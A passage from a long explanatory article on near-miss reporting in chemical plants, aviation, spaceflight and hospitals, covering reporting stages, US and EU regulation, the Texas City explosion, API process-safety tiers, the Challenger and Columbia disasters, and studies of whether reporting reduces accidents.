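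Each company runs its own near-miss program, and most of what it learns stays inside the company. A full account of a near miss may reveal to competitors how the company runs a reaction, or may help someone who later sues. The Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry body, runs a database in which member companies share incidents without names, but they choose what to send. A short, disguised account may also be hard to use. *A Miss, Amiss, a Near Miss*, which describes one specialty chemical company's program, warns that even broad-minded people struggle to learn from a brief description of another site's incident.

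No central body sees most of the industry's near misses, so whether anyone learns from one depends mainly on the plant where it occurred.

### Seven stages from event to repair

For *Near-miss incident management in the chemical process industry*, Phimister, Oktem and colleagues (2003) conducted more than 100 interviews at 20 chemical and pharmaceutical sites. They divided the work of a near-miss program into seven stages. In a near miss, for example, an operator might open the wrong valve, so that solvent starts flowing into a hot reactor, then see the pressure rising a minute later and close the valve.

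The first stage is identification, in which someone should recognize that an event was a near miss. This fails if the operator thinks of the event as an ordinary slip, or if the site's definition of a near miss covers only leaks.

In the second stage, reporting, a worker records the near miss. She may not bother if the form takes an hour, if she expects blame or teasing, or if nobody answered her last report. The consultancy Process Improvement Institute writes in *Get Near Misses Reported* that very few near misses get reported in the chemical industry.

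In the third stage, prioritization and distribution, a supervisor reads the report, decides how much attention it deserves, and sends it to people who can investigate. He needs to judge the event by what would have happened if the operator had looked away for another five minutes. If he judges it by its outcome, he will mark it as trivial, because nothing spilled.

The investigators then carry out a causal analysis, which should explain why the near miss happened. The analysis loses most of its value if they stop at "the operator opened the wrong valve" and never notice that two identical, unlabeled handles sit side by side.

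In the fifth stage, solution identification, engineers use the explanation to work out what to change. Retraining the operator is cheap but does not change the handles. An interlock that keeps the valve shut while the reactor is hot would protect against everyone's mistakes, though the engineers must check that it does not block the valve when somebody needs to open it.

Dissemination, the sixth stage, means telling the people who will make the planned changes what to do, and telling anyone with similar equipment what was learned. A maintenance crew may get its instructions while staff at the company's other plant, which has the same pair of handles, hear nothing.

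In the last stage, resolution, somebody makes the change, checks that it works and tells the operator. Plants often have to wait for a shutdown to make the change. If a manager closes the report when issuing the work order, nobody may notice if the work is never done.

Because each stage can work only with what the previous one passes on, the losses multiply. The shares in this table are invented.

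| Stage | Share that gets through | Left from 1,000 near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | 50% | 500 |
| Reporting | 40% | 200 |
| Prioritization and distribution | 80% | 160 |
| Causal analysis | 70% | 112 |
| Solution identification | 80% | 90 |
| Dissemination | 90% | 81 |
| Resolution | 80% | 65 |

No stage here loses more than 60% of what it receives, yet only 65 of the 1,000 near misses lead to a completed repair. If the company made the last five stages perfect, it would still act on only 200. Doubling the share of events that people report would raise the 65 to 129, provided the investigators could handle twice as many reports. Early losses are also harder to discover, because an auditor can find a work order that has been open for two years but has no record of a near miss that nobody reported.

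A near-miss program can overlook some events with little harm. If ten operators confuse the same two handles and one of them reports it, the plant can fix the handles. Overlooking a whole class of events does much more harm, and this can happen even in a program that seems to be working well.

Van der Schaaf and Kanse (2004), in *Checking for Biases in Incident Reporting*, studied a Dutch chemical plant whose 200 employees and contractors together filed about two reports a day and were guaranteed freedom from punishment. Hardly any of the reports they examined described a mistake that the person reporting had made and then corrected. The researchers asked the operators on one shift to keep confidential diaries for 15 working days. The 21 who took part recorded 33 such corrected mistakes and said they would have reported only three of them to the plant's system.

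That one crew corrected just over two of its own mistakes per shift, about as many as all the reports the whole plant filed in a day. The operators thought these mistakes could have had consequences as serious as those of the events that were normally reported. They said they would not have reported them because there was nothing to learn, because the system was not meant for such events, or because they had put everything right. Nobody mentioned fear or shame, the reasons some managers had expected, so promises of immunity are unlikely to bring in these reports. The study was small and covered only one plant, but it shows that a steady flow of reports can leave out many of the mistakes that operators correct themselves.

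### What the law requires

American law requires chemical companies to investigate serious near misses but does not require them to send the results to anyone. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued its process safety rule in 1992, after an explosion at a plant in Pasadena, Texas, killed 23 people. Under the rule, plants that hold large amounts of listed toxic or flammable chemicals must investigate every incident that caused, or "could reasonably have resulted in", a catastrophic release.

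An investigation must begin within 48 hours, and the team must include someone who knows the process. The company has to record the contributing factors, act on the recommendations, review the findings with affected workers and keep the report for five years. But the company itself judges whether an event could reasonably have ended in a catastrophe. If it decides that the operator's use of the wrong valve could not have caused one, it need not investigate or tell OSHA about the decision.

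The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which protects people outside the plant, added its own risk management rule in 1996, with a similar duty to investigate. The rule also requires each site to send the EPA a five-year history of accidents that caused deaths, injuries, evacuations or significant damage, but this history does not include near misses.

The European Union's Seveso III directive of 2012 goes slightly further. It requires operators of the more hazardous sites to have a procedure for reporting near misses internally, particularly those in which a protective measure failed. National governments must notify the European Commission of major accidents, such as a release that kills one person or puts six workers in hospital for at least a day. They are also supposed to report near misses they consider technically interesting. Engineers can use the resulting database to learn about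 unusual events, but not to work out how often near misses happen, because each government decides which ones are interesting enough to report.

In 2024 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) added requirements to its Risk Management Program (RMP) rules, including outside audits for some sites and root-cause investigations after reportable accidents. Companies must comply with both by May 10, 2027, according to Mondaq's *RMP Rulemaking Redux* (2026). On February 24, 2026, the EPA proposed to rescind or modify most of the 2024 additions, according to National Law Review's *EPA Proposes to Revise RMP Regulations (Again)* (2026). The Office of Management and Budget lists the change as a proposed rule, so the 2024 requirements still stand.

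The EPA expects its proposed rollback of chemical safety requirements to save companies about $240 million a year. It says it wants to remove burdens where no specific data show that the requirements reduce accidents. It also notes that reportable accidents had already fallen from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023, according to Mondaq's *EPA's Proposed Rule Signals Rollback Of Chemical Safety Requirements* (2026). The decline is fair evidence that sites were improving without the added requirements, but much weaker evidence that those requirements would not prevent any accidents. The accident count also gives a small leak the same weight as a disaster. An agency that also collected near misses would have many more events with which to test a rule.

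The Chemical Safety Board, an independent federal body modeled on the NTSB with fewer than 50 employees, investigates the causes of chemical accidents but cannot write rules or impose fines. The White House wants to close it, arguing that it duplicates the work of the EPA and OSHA. According to WTOP News' *Trump administration wants to close the watchdog investigating West Virginia’s chemical disasters* (2026), the Board's defenders reply that those agencies look mainly for broken rules, while the Board investigates why accidents happen. The Board called an EPA proposal "a significant step backwards".

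On May 26, 2026, a disaster at a pulp and paper mill in Longview, Washington, killed 11 people. Days later, a House committee considered cutting the Chemical Safety Board's budget from $14.4 million to about $8.2 million, according to Chemical Processing's *Congress Considers Drastic Budget Cuts to Chemical Safety Board*. The committee instead approved $14 million, KIRO 7's *Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board at risk of losing funding* (2026) reported, but the full Congress still has to agree. Federal agencies are running on a stopgap law that expires on December 11, 2026, described in National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026).

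Even with its full budget, the Board can investigate only a few accidents a year. Companies must notify it of releases that kill or seriously injure someone or do major damage, but not of near misses. The Board usually learns about a plant's earlier warnings only when it investigates a disaster.

### The explosion at Texas City

On March 23, 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, restarted a 170-foot tower that separated ingredients of gasoline. For more than three hours they pumped liquid in without letting any out. The level gauge covered only the bottom of the tower. It showed less than ten feet and falling while the liquid rose past 150 feet. One high-level alarm had sounded early, but the operators were used to starting the tower with the level above that point. A second alarm, set slightly higher, failed to sound.

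Liquid spilled into the pipe at the top of the tower, and relief valves opened to protect the equipment. They sent the liquid to a blowdown drum, a vessel whose tall stack was open to the air. The liquid overflowed from the stack and formed a vapor cloud, which an idling truck's engine probably ignited. The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180. All the dead were contractors in or near temporary office trailers that BP had placed close to the drum for their work on another part of the refinery.

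The Chemical Safety Board found that most startups of the tower in the previous five years had involved abnormally high liquid levels and pressures, and that BP had not investigated them as near misses. Between 1994 and 2004, the blowdown drum had released flammable material in at least eight serious incidents, but BP had no central record that would have shown the pattern. In 2002, engineers proposed connecting the drum to a flare, which would have burned the vapor off safely, but the refinery chose a cheaper option.

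The refinery failed to act on these warnings at different stages of the process Phimister and colleagues describe. It didn't identify the high startups as warnings, probably because they had come to look normal, like the foam strikes on the space shuttle. People recognized the releases from the drum, but without a common record nobody could analyze them together. The proposal to connect a flare reached the solution stage, but managers turned it down.

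Managers had been watching the refinery's rate of recordable injuries, such as cuts, falls and strains. In 2004 that rate was the lowest in the refinery's history, even though superheated water had killed two workers that September. The Board reported that leaks and other losses of containment rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. It concluded that the low injury rate had given a false picture of the refinery's safety.

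At the Board's urging, BP set up an independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state, to examine safety management at all five of its American refineries. The Baker panel reported in January 2007 that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for a sign that its processes were acceptably safe. It also found weaknesses in how the refineries reported near misses and looked for root causes. The panel was not asked to explain the explosion at Texas City, but its findings suggest that BP's safety problems were not confined to that refinery.

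A better indicator might not have been enough. In a survey shortly before the explosion, many of the refinery's workers said they feared a catastrophe, and its safety plan for 2005 listed a death at the site as a key risk. BP's head office had nevertheless challenged its refineries to cut their budgets by 25% that year. A rising count of leaks would have given local managers a stronger argument against the cuts, but they already had good arguments and had failed to persuade head office.

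### Counting leaks instead of injuries

The Board asked the American Petroleum Institute (API), an oil industry association, and the United Steelworkers union to develop a standard way of measuring process safety. The union withdrew before the work was finished, and API published the voluntary standard, Recommended Practice 754, in 2010. It sorts events and conditions into four tiers, illustrated here with the imaginary fuel depot and its overfilled tank.

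| Tier | What it counts | Example at the depot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Releases with serious consequences or above a high threshold | 2,000 kg of gasoline spills over the rim within an hour |
| 2 | Smaller releases | 200 kg of gasoline spills over the rim within an hour |
| 3 | Challenges to the safety systems | The automatic valve has to shut the pipe |
| 4 | Weaknesses in the plant's routine safety work | The test of the high-level alarm is three months overdue |

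A release belongs in Tier 1 if it kills someone, injures a worker badly enough to need days off, leads officials to order an evacuation, or causes a fire or explosion with at least $100,000 of damage. A harmless release also counts if it is large enough. The threshold is 1,000 kg in an hour for gasoline outdoors but only 25 kg for chlorine. Tier 2 uses the same kinds of criteria with lower limits, typically a tenth of the quantity. Gasoline that spills into the walled area around a tank still counts, because it has escaped from the equipment meant to hold it.

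Tier 3 includes most of what this industry would call a near miss, such as a relief valve that opens, a pressure that exceeds its safe limit, or an inspection that finds a pipe wall too thin. Tier 4 covers problems such as late repairs, outdated procedures and unfinished training. Engineers call Tier 1 a lagging indicator, because it counts past failures, and Tier 4 a leading indicator, because it should give warning of future ones.

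At Texas City, the tower's abnormal startups would have appeared in Tier 3, and the neglected alarms and instruments in Tier 4. Some of the releases from the drum might have been large enough for Tier 1 or 2.

The first two tiers have fixed definitions, so companies can publish their rates and compare them. Each site chooses its own measures for the other two tiers, since a refinery and a chlorine plant have different safety systems. This makes sense for the people running the site, but it prevents outsiders from pooling data from the tiers that contain the most warnings. A plant can also easily meet Tier 4 measures on paper by completing every inspection on time, even if it does them all badly.

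### Do lower-tier events predict higher-tier ones?

People usually draw the four tiers as a pyramid, which encourages the same assumption as Heinrich's ratio, that fewer events at the bottom will mean fewer at the top. There is little evidence for this, mainly because serious releases are rare.

Suppose 100 plants have 20 Tier 1 events in a year, and the 50 plants with the most Tier 3 events are 50% more likely to have a Tier 1 event than the other 50. On average, the first group would have 12 of the 20 Tier 1 events. A simple statistical test could distinguish the difference from chance only if the split were at least 15 to 5, which would happen about one year in eight. Even after five years and 100 events, the test would fail to detect the difference slightly more than half the time. A single plant has too few Tier 1 events to check its own Tier 3 figures this way.

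Tier 3 totals also depend on how willing people are to report, as NASA's do. If figures from different plants are pooled, Tier 3 events could even appear to protect against accidents, because plants with good reporting may record more of these events and have fewer accidents. Automatic counts from each plant's control system would avoid this problem.

The EPA's accident histories are the largest body of data on American plants, but researchers have drawn few firm conclusions from them. OSHA predicted that its 1992 rule would cut the risk by 80% within six to ten years and prevent 264 deaths a year. Rosenthal and colleagues cite an analysis of the first accident histories, for 1995 to 1999, which found no statistically significant trend in accidents or injuries. European records of major accidents showed no clear decline either.

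Rosenthal and colleagues saw two possible explanations. Either good management systems do not prevent major accidents, or the rules had not led companies to adopt good ones. They favored the second, but the accident data alone are not enough to show which is right. The period was also a poor test of the EPA's rule, because sites did not have to file their first risk management plans until June 1999.

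They proposed comparing sites that had reported an accident with similar sites that had not, and asking both the same questions about how they manage safety. This makes much better use of rare accidents than waiting for a trend, since a researcher can start with every site that had one. However, some respondents would already know that their plant had had an accident, which could bias their answers about its management. The researchers therefore also wanted to survey sites first and wait to see which ones had accidents, though that takes years.

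A lesser event is most likely to predict a larger accident when it is a recognizable part of that accident, as Yorio and Moore's mining data suggested. The number of times a tank's last safety valve has to act should therefore be a better indicator of the risk of a large spill than a Tier 3 total that combines valve activations with thin pipes and minor leaks. Managers at Texas City could have acted on the tower's repeated high liquid levels without proof that Tier 3 events predict Tier 1 events in general, because liquid rising too high in that tower was the first step of the accident.

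## Whether reporting reduces accidents, and under what conditions

American airline travel became much safer in the decades after NASA began collecting confidential reports in 1976, but the reports may account for only a small part of the improvement. The crash at Mount Weather that led to NASA's program also led the FAA to require large airliners to carry a device that warns pilots when they are flying toward the ground. Both changes came within two years of the crash and addressed the same danger. Collision-avoidance systems, better simulators and more reliable engines followed.

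The effect of reporting on accidents is hard to isolate in the nuclear and chemical industries because other safety measures were introduced at about the same time. After Three Mile Island, reactor owners retrained their operators while the NRC was starting to score accident precursors. OSHA's 1992 rule required chemical plants to investigate near misses, but it also required training, inspections and written procedures.

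The number of reports does not show whether reporting reduces accidents, because it rises when people are more candid as well as when work is more dangerous. Edmondson (1996), in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, found more recorded drug errors in better-led hospital units, apparently because nurses there were less afraid to admit them. In construction, *Improving Safety Performance of Construction Workers through Learning from Incidents* cites research in which managers' commitment to safety increased the number of incidents reported and reduced the number that occurred.

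### What a convincing test would need

A good test would compare sites that have a reporting program with similar sites that do not yet have one, preferably with the starting order assigned at random. It would measure outcomes that do not depend on anyone's willingness to report, such as deaths, or injuries that outside reviewers find in medical records. It would also record what each site fixed because of a report, since reporting can prevent accidents only if it leads to changes.

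The test would also need about 350 serious accidents at sites without the program, and 280 at an equal number of sites with it, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% reduction. A hospital system or an industry that counts broken bones can have that many accidents, but airlines and reactor operators have too few of the accidents they most want to prevent.

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs a national network of hospitals, has come close to this design with a different safety measure, training surgical teams to communicate better. *Association Between Implementation of a Medical Team Training Program and Surgical Mortality* (Neily, Mills and colleagues, 2010) compared 74 hospitals that had completed the training with 34 that had not yet done so. Deaths after surgery fell by 18% in the first group and 7% in the second. The order of training was not random, so the groups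 may have differed in other ways, but the comparison is much better than a before-and-after count.

Evidence for near-miss reporting is usually weaker. *Relationship Between Companies' Responses to Near-Miss Reports and Turnover Intentions of Workers* cites several studies in which companies that analyzed near misses and acted on them later had fewer serious accidents, but notes that few studies have examined how adequate the companies' responses were. *The importance of near miss reporting to further improve safety performance* (Jones, Kirchsteiger and Bjerke, 1999) describes an often-cited example from the Norwegian company Norsk Hydro, in which injuries that led to lost working time fell by more than half at some operations as near-miss reporting increased. The reports may well have helped, but a company that persuades its workers to report near misses is probably improving other things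 too, and nobody can separate the effects without a comparison group.

### What the studies of miners measured

For *The role of risk avoidance and locus of control*, Haas and Yorio (2019) surveyed 1,334 workers at 20 American mines. They asked the workers how many near misses they had experienced in the past six months and how strongly they agreed with statements such as "I prefer to avoid risks." Workers reported an average of 0.83 near misses, and 57% reported none.

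Each additional point on the six-point scale of risk avoidance was associated with 34% fewer near misses, after adjustment for age, experience, education, sex and type of job. (The paper's abstract gives 30%.) Workers who felt more in control of what happened to them also had fewer near misses, and the association between risk avoidance and fewer near misses was somewhat stronger among them.

Cautious workers may have fewer near misses, but surviving a near miss may also make people more willing to take risks. Either would produce the same pattern in the survey, which measured attitudes and events at the same time. The survey also did not compare mines with and without a reporting program, so it provides little evidence on whether reporting prevents accidents.

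For *Learning from Workers' Near-miss Reports to Improve Organizational Management*, Haas, Demich and McGuire (2020) collected all 249 reports that workers at one sand and gravel company filed over three months in 2018. They discarded 82, about a third. Most of these described events away from work, such as another driver running a red light, and 15 gave too little detail about a hazard to be useful.

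The researchers rated the other 167 by how likely an accident was and how bad it could have been. They classed 26% as critical risks and 19% as low. In 24 cases, they thought an accident was likely and could have killed or permanently disabled someone. These ratings do not seem to fit Heinrich's triangle, which has a broad base of trivial events, but workers may not have bothered to report trivial ones.

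The company tended to respond to the more dangerous events by telling people to follow safe procedures, often because somebody had ignored one. These instructions cost less than redesigning equipment, but they depend on the same behavior that has just failed. Haas and colleagues documented what the program collected but did not examine whether accidents fell afterward, so their study cannot establish whether the program prevented any.

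Experiencing a near miss may not be enough to teach workers much. *Occupational health and safety culture in coal mining*, a survey of Turkish coal miners, found that near-miss experience had no significant effect on any measure of safety culture. The study suggests underreporting and poor feedback as possible reasons.

### Which near misses airlines learned from

*Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) is the best statistical study of the question. It used data on American airlines from 1990 to 2007 to test whether an airline's safety improved after it, or other airlines, had accidents and near misses. Its fixed-effects Poisson regression is designed for counts of rare events. The model compares each airline with itself over time, so permanent differences between airlines, such as one flying mainly to difficult airports, cannot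 produce a false result.

Airlines improved after their own accidents, after other airlines' accidents, and after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after other near misses. According to Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder*, the airlines learned when a near miss belonged to a recognized category of events known to have caused accidents before.

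This result is encouraging for familiar hazards, since an airline can learn about them without having a crash of its own. It is much less encouraging for the main promise of near-miss programs, which is to reveal a danger before it has killed anyone. The study also did not test NASA's program or any other, because it measured what followed the events, not what a reporting system added. An obvious danger may lead to new equipment and regulation as well as reports, and comparing an airline with itself does not control for influences that change over time.

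Madsen and colleagues use Southwest Airlines flight 1455 to illustrate near misses that organizations don't learn from. On March 5, 2000, the Boeing 737 landed too fast after a steep approach to a short runway at Burbank, California, crashed through a metal fence and stopped near a gas station. Pilots had previously flown similar approaches without an accident. The airline could have learned from each of those landings that its pilots were relying on the runway being long enough, but it was easier to regard them as ordinary.

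Even good counts can be hard to interpret. Georgetown University describes a month of data from four airports where equipment tracked aircraft on the ground. No two aircraft collided on a taxiway, but some came within three seconds of a possible collision:

| Airport | Encounters between aircraft | Within three seconds of collision | Rate per 100,000 encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York (Kennedy) | 148,883 | 8 | 5 |
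| Minneapolis–St. Paul | 64,607 | 6 | 9 |
| Memphis | 16,433 | 5 | 30 |
| Atlanta | 253,360 | 21 | 8 |

The university says that such situations were 31% more frequent at Atlanta than at Minneapolis, but by its own figures Atlanta's rate was about 11% lower than Minneapolis's. Memphis had the highest rate, though it was based on only five events. The researchers ask whether a high rate means that an airport is dangerous or that its crews are skilled at working close together, but one month without a collision is not enough evidence to tell.

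### Why a lucky escape is reassuring

Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley of Georgetown University studied why people fail to learn from near misses. For *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), they asked students and NASA staff and contractors to rate the manager of a space mission. Some read that the mission had succeeded, some that it had escaped failure by luck, and some that it had failed. Participants rated the lucky manager about the same as the successful one, and both significantly higher than the manager whose mission had failed.

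In further experiments, participants chose between a safer and a riskier option. Those who knew of an earlier near miss chose the riskier option more often and felt it was less dangerous.

This could be sensible, since surviving a risk is some evidence that the risk is small. But one escape is very weak evidence. Suppose an engineer thinks a new machine is equally likely to have a 1% or a 10% chance of disaster on each run. Her estimate of the chance of disaster on the next run is 5.5%. One run without a disaster should lower it only to about 5.3%, and ten such runs to 3.5%.

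Suppose a bad machine finishes a run safely but with a scorched seal 30% of the time, and a good machine does so 3% of the time. If the machine's first run ends this way, her estimate of the chance that it is bad should rise to 9.2%, even though the run ended safely. Whether a near miss should reassure or alarm depends on how much more often it happens in a dangerous system than in a safe one.

Dillon and Tinsley considered whether their participants were doing a calculation like this, and concluded that people felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. If so, giving managers a more accurate probability may not be enough to change what they do.

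Experts showed the effect too. Newswise reported in 2011 on experiments that Dillon, Tinsley and Matthew Cronin ran with members of the public and with professionals in risk analysis and natural disasters. In both groups, people who had escaped flood damage by luck bought less flood insurance than others, and those who had escaped a hurricane by luck were less willing to evacuate before the next one.

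How people describe a near miss can reverse its effect on whether they take precautions. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, studied why people prepare badly for hazards they already know about. Dillon's *Close encounters* explains the distinction that came out of this research. If a tree falls beside a house, the owner can think that the house survived the storm or that the tree almost crushed the bedroom. People who see the escape as a disaster that nearly happened are more likely to take precautions.

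The experiments mostly tested decisions on paper, and people who face a real storm may behave differently. Dillon mentions a study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter of two hurricanes in 1996. Bertha missed South Carolina after people there had evacuated, but this played only a minor role in their decisions when Fran approached later that year. The experiments are still a good reason to ask whoever writes a near-miss report to state what would have happened without the luck.

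### Challenger and Columbia

The space shuttle program shows how the reassurance can build over years. Each shuttle used two booster rockets made of stacked segments, with a pair of rubber O-rings sealing each joint. The designers assumed that hot gas would never damage the rings. After the second flight, in November 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one of them. Later flights also had damage, but the boosters kept working. Managers at NASA and at the boosters' manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, came to accept some erosion as normal.

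Officials treated the damage as evidence of safety. In one case gas had eroded a ring to a third of its radius, and because a ring could survive much deeper erosion, they claimed a safety factor of three. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the presidential commission that investigated the disaster, objected that the design allowed for no erosion at all. Any erosion meant that the engineers did not understand the joint, so they had no basis for assuming that erosion on the next flight would stop at a third.

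On January 27, 1986, with freezing weather forecast, Thiokol's engineers advised against launching *Challenger* at temperatures below 53°F, the coldest they had experience with. NASA managers challenged this advice, and Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff the next morning, killing its crew of seven.

The engineers were right about the cold but had trouble proving it. Rings had been damaged on warm days as well as cold ones, so a list of the damaged flights showed no clear pattern. The pattern became clear only when the commission later added the undamaged flights, which were already in the records. All four flights with ring temperatures of 63°F or below had suffered damage, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, there would have been about a 1 in 300 chance that the seven damaged flights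 included all four of the coldest.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), called this process the "normalization of deviance" and argued that managers had not knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. Each decision to fly seemed reasonable because it went only slightly beyond the previous one and the earlier successes seemed to support it. This problem is harder to solve than recklessness, because a rule against ignoring warnings does not help people who no longer recognize them as warnings.

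NASA changed its organization after *Challenger*, but seventeen years later it lost *Columbia* after accepting repeated strikes by insulating foam from the shuttle's fuel tank. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014) counts at least seven earlier launches with the failure that destroyed *Columbia*. Photographs showed foam coming off the tank on 65 missions, so that count probably includes only large pieces from one part of the tank.

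The foam that fatally damaged *Columbia* came from the external tank's bipod ramp. Foam from the same ramp had hit a booster in October 2002, two flights earlier. NASA had formally classified previous foam losses from the ramp as anomalies, but this time managers only asked for an analysis and let its deadline slip until after *Columbia*'s launch. They had a record of the hazard and a procedure for escalating it, but did not use them to halt flights.

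A simple record of launch outcomes could not have revealed either danger. The shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew before *Challenger*'s last flight. *Evaluating Failures and near Misses in Human Spaceflight History* points out that a program with many near misses can look more reliable on such a record than a consistently healthy program with a single unusual failure.

Some evidence suggests that leaders can make people more alert to near misses. BYU News describes a study of problems recorded on NASA's unmanned missions from 1989 to 2010. Staff recognized more events as near misses when leaders emphasized safety over other goals and stressed the project's importance. A falling number of near misses at such an organization can therefore be a bad sign, because staff may be recognizing fewer of them. The study did not test whether greater recognition led to fewer failures.

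### Hospitals copy aviation

Hospitals have made the largest attempt to copy aviation's reporting systems. In 1999 the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, estimated in *To Err Is Human* that medical errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 hospital patients a year in the United States. The figure is disputed, but harm was clearly common enough that hospitals could have learned much from actual injuries. Supporters of near-miss reporting wanted additional warnings and hoped people would speak more freely about mistakes that had hurt nobody.

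Barach and Small (2000), in *Reporting and preventing medical mishaps*, examined near-miss systems in aviation, nuclear power, petrochemicals and other industries. They noted that near misses happen between 3 and 300 times as often as harmful events. They recommended confidentiality, protection from punishment, an independent organization to receive the reports, and quick feedback to the people who file them. These features were common among the established systems they surveyed, but such a survey cannot show which features made the systems succeed, or whether failed programs had the same ones.

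From 2003, England's National Reporting and Learning System collected staff reports forwarded by hospitals, and by the end of the 2010s it was receiving about two million a year. Learn from Patient Safety Events had replaced it by 2024. The new service makes it easier for people outside hospitals, such as family doctors, to record events, and it also accepts accounts of good care.

In 2000 the VA agreed with NASA to set up a confidential reporting system modeled on the one for pilots. NASA received the reports and removed the names. This system remained a supplement to the VA's internal program, in which staff score an event by what happened and by how badly it could have ended. A high score leads to a full investigation even if the patient was unharmed. The hospital's director must then accept each recommendation or explain in writing why not. Controllers in Washington apparently never received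 that kind of answer about Route 4.

In most American hospitals, fear of lawsuits is a bigger obstacle to reporting than fear of a regulator. The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 therefore created a legal privilege for analyses that hospitals prepare for a registered Patient Safety Organization. A patient who sues generally cannot obtain these analyses or use them in court. The privilege has exceptions, including a narrow one for crimes, and it does not cover medical records, so patients can still use those to show what happened to them. The act also forbids hospitals to punish staff who report in good faith.

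The US Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 protects hospitals' safety reports from disclosure, but this protection has proved less certain than it sounds. In 2014 Kentucky's supreme court ruled in *Tibbs v. Bunnell* that a hospital could not use the act to withhold an incident report that state law required it to create. The act also divided the reports among dozens of organizations, and the national database meant to combine them did not publish its first figures until 2019.

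### Why millions of reports achieved less than people hoped

Hospital reporting systems miss most of the harm that occurs. *Sensitivity of routine system for reporting patient safety incidents in an NHS hospital* (Sari, Sheldon and colleagues, 2007) describes a review of the records of 1,006 admissions at one English hospital. Reviewers found that 110 patients had been harmed, and staff had reported six of those cases. In the United States, the health department's inspector general found in 2012 that hospital staff had reported only about 14% of the harmful events that reviewers identified.

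Near misses probably go unreported even more often. *Near-miss organizational learning in nursing within a tertiary hospital* describes a hospital where the rules required nurses to report near misses, but the reporting system contained only 22 for all of 2020. Many nurses preferred to fix the immediate problem and carry on, much like the operators at the Dutch chemical plant.

Missing reports matter more because hospitals learn too little from the ones they receive. At ten minutes each, two million reports a year would occupy about 200 people full time. Many of the reports concern patients who fell or developed pressure sores. Hospitals already know about both problems, so another thousand such reports add little and make it harder to find one about an unfamiliar fault in a drug pump.

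A higher reporting rate does not identify a safer hospital. In *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*, Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015) found no association between English hospitals' reporting rates and their death rates. This would be expected if reporting rates reflect both staff's willingness to report and the danger to patients, so the result does not show that reporting is useless.

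Defenders of reporting reply that hospitals copied aviation badly. Carl Macrae, a researcher on safety and risk, argued in 2016 that healthcare had concentrated on collecting large numbers of reports, whereas airlines mainly use reports to find unfamiliar risks and decide what to investigate. Haas and Yorio quote his complaint that this flawed adaptation left staff with "confused and contradictory approaches to reporting and learning". Hospitals also usually ask staff to report to their employer, and few have anything like the FAA's power to change a procedure everywhere at once.

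This defense is reasonable, but it needs an example of a health system that copied aviation well and became safer. The VA is the best candidate. *Incorrect Surgical Procedures Within and Outside of the Operating Room* (Neily, Mills and colleagues, 2011) counted reports of operations on the wrong patient or body part, or with the wrong implant, and reports of similar errors that staff caught in time.

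| Period | Harmful or completed errors per month | Close calls per month |
|---|---|---|
| January 2001 to June 2006 | 3.21 | 1.97 |
| July 2006 to December 2009 | 2.40 | 3.24 |

Completed errors fell by a quarter while close calls rose by nearly two thirds, which is what one would expect if staff were catching more errors before they reached the patient. Both numbers should have fallen if staff had merely become less candid, or risen if surgery had become more dangerous. An operation on the wrong leg is also hard to conceal. However, the second period coincides with the VA's team training, which may have produced much of the improvement, and there was no comparison group.

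### The programs compared

| Program | Who reports | Who receives | Protection | Analysis | Power to compel a fix | Best evidence of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's aviation system | Pilots, controllers and others | NASA | Confidentiality; limited immunity from FAA penalties | Experts read every report and study some fully | None | Individual hazards fixed; about one alert in seven known to have led to action |
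| Airline programs and ASIAS | Pilots; aircraft recorders | Airline, union and FAA; pooled data go to MITRE | No discipline for accepted reports; restricted access to pooled data | Event reviews and counts from flight data | The FAA can make rules; ASIAS cannot | 19 safety enhancements, with no measure of accidents avoided |
| NRC precursor program | Reactor owners, by law; inspectors | NRC | None; penalties for concealment | Probabilistic risk assessment | The NRC can order changes or a shutdown | Fewer serious precursors, for which the program may not be responsible |
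| Chemical company programs | Workers | Employer | Varies by company | Root-cause analysis | Managers can order repairs | Fewer injuries as reporting rose, without a comparison group |
| England's national system | Health staff | Employer and national health service | Names removed nationally; no general immunity | Review of the most serious cases; searches for patterns | National alerts that hospitals must act on | No link between reporting rates and death rates |
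| VA internal program | Hospital staff | VA | Confidentiality; intentional harm excluded | Scoring by possible harm; root-cause analysis | The hospital director must accept or answer each proposal | Fewer wrong-site and similar errors while close calls rose |
| US Patient Safety Organizations | Hospitals | Registered private bodies | Legal privilege | Varies by organization | None | Hospitals say they find them useful |

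The programs in this table do not combine legal protection and independence with the power to punish or order changes. NASA can promise confidentiality partly because it has no such power, but this also means it cannot order an airport to repaint a taxiway. The NRC can punish companies and order changes, and it gives them no immunity. Its approach works because reactors are few, inspectors are on site, and the law defines most of what a company must report. In an industry without those conditions, companies would probably not report under the same approach.

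None of the evidence in the last column isolates a program's effect on accidents. The evidence that individual reports lead to repairs is much better, and it supports the more modest claim that reporting is worthwhile where one report can reveal a hazard that someone can remove cheaply.

### What a program needs

Several requirements have evidence behind them, although it comes from experiments, records and case histories more than from trials of whole programs:

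- **Judge an event by how it could have ended.** The experiments with NASA staff and risk professionals support this directly, because people otherwise treated escapes as successes.
- **Look hardest at events that fit no familiar category.** Airlines did not improve after near misses whose danger was unclear.
- **Keep data on normal operations.** The O-ring records made sense only when the commission included the undamaged flights.
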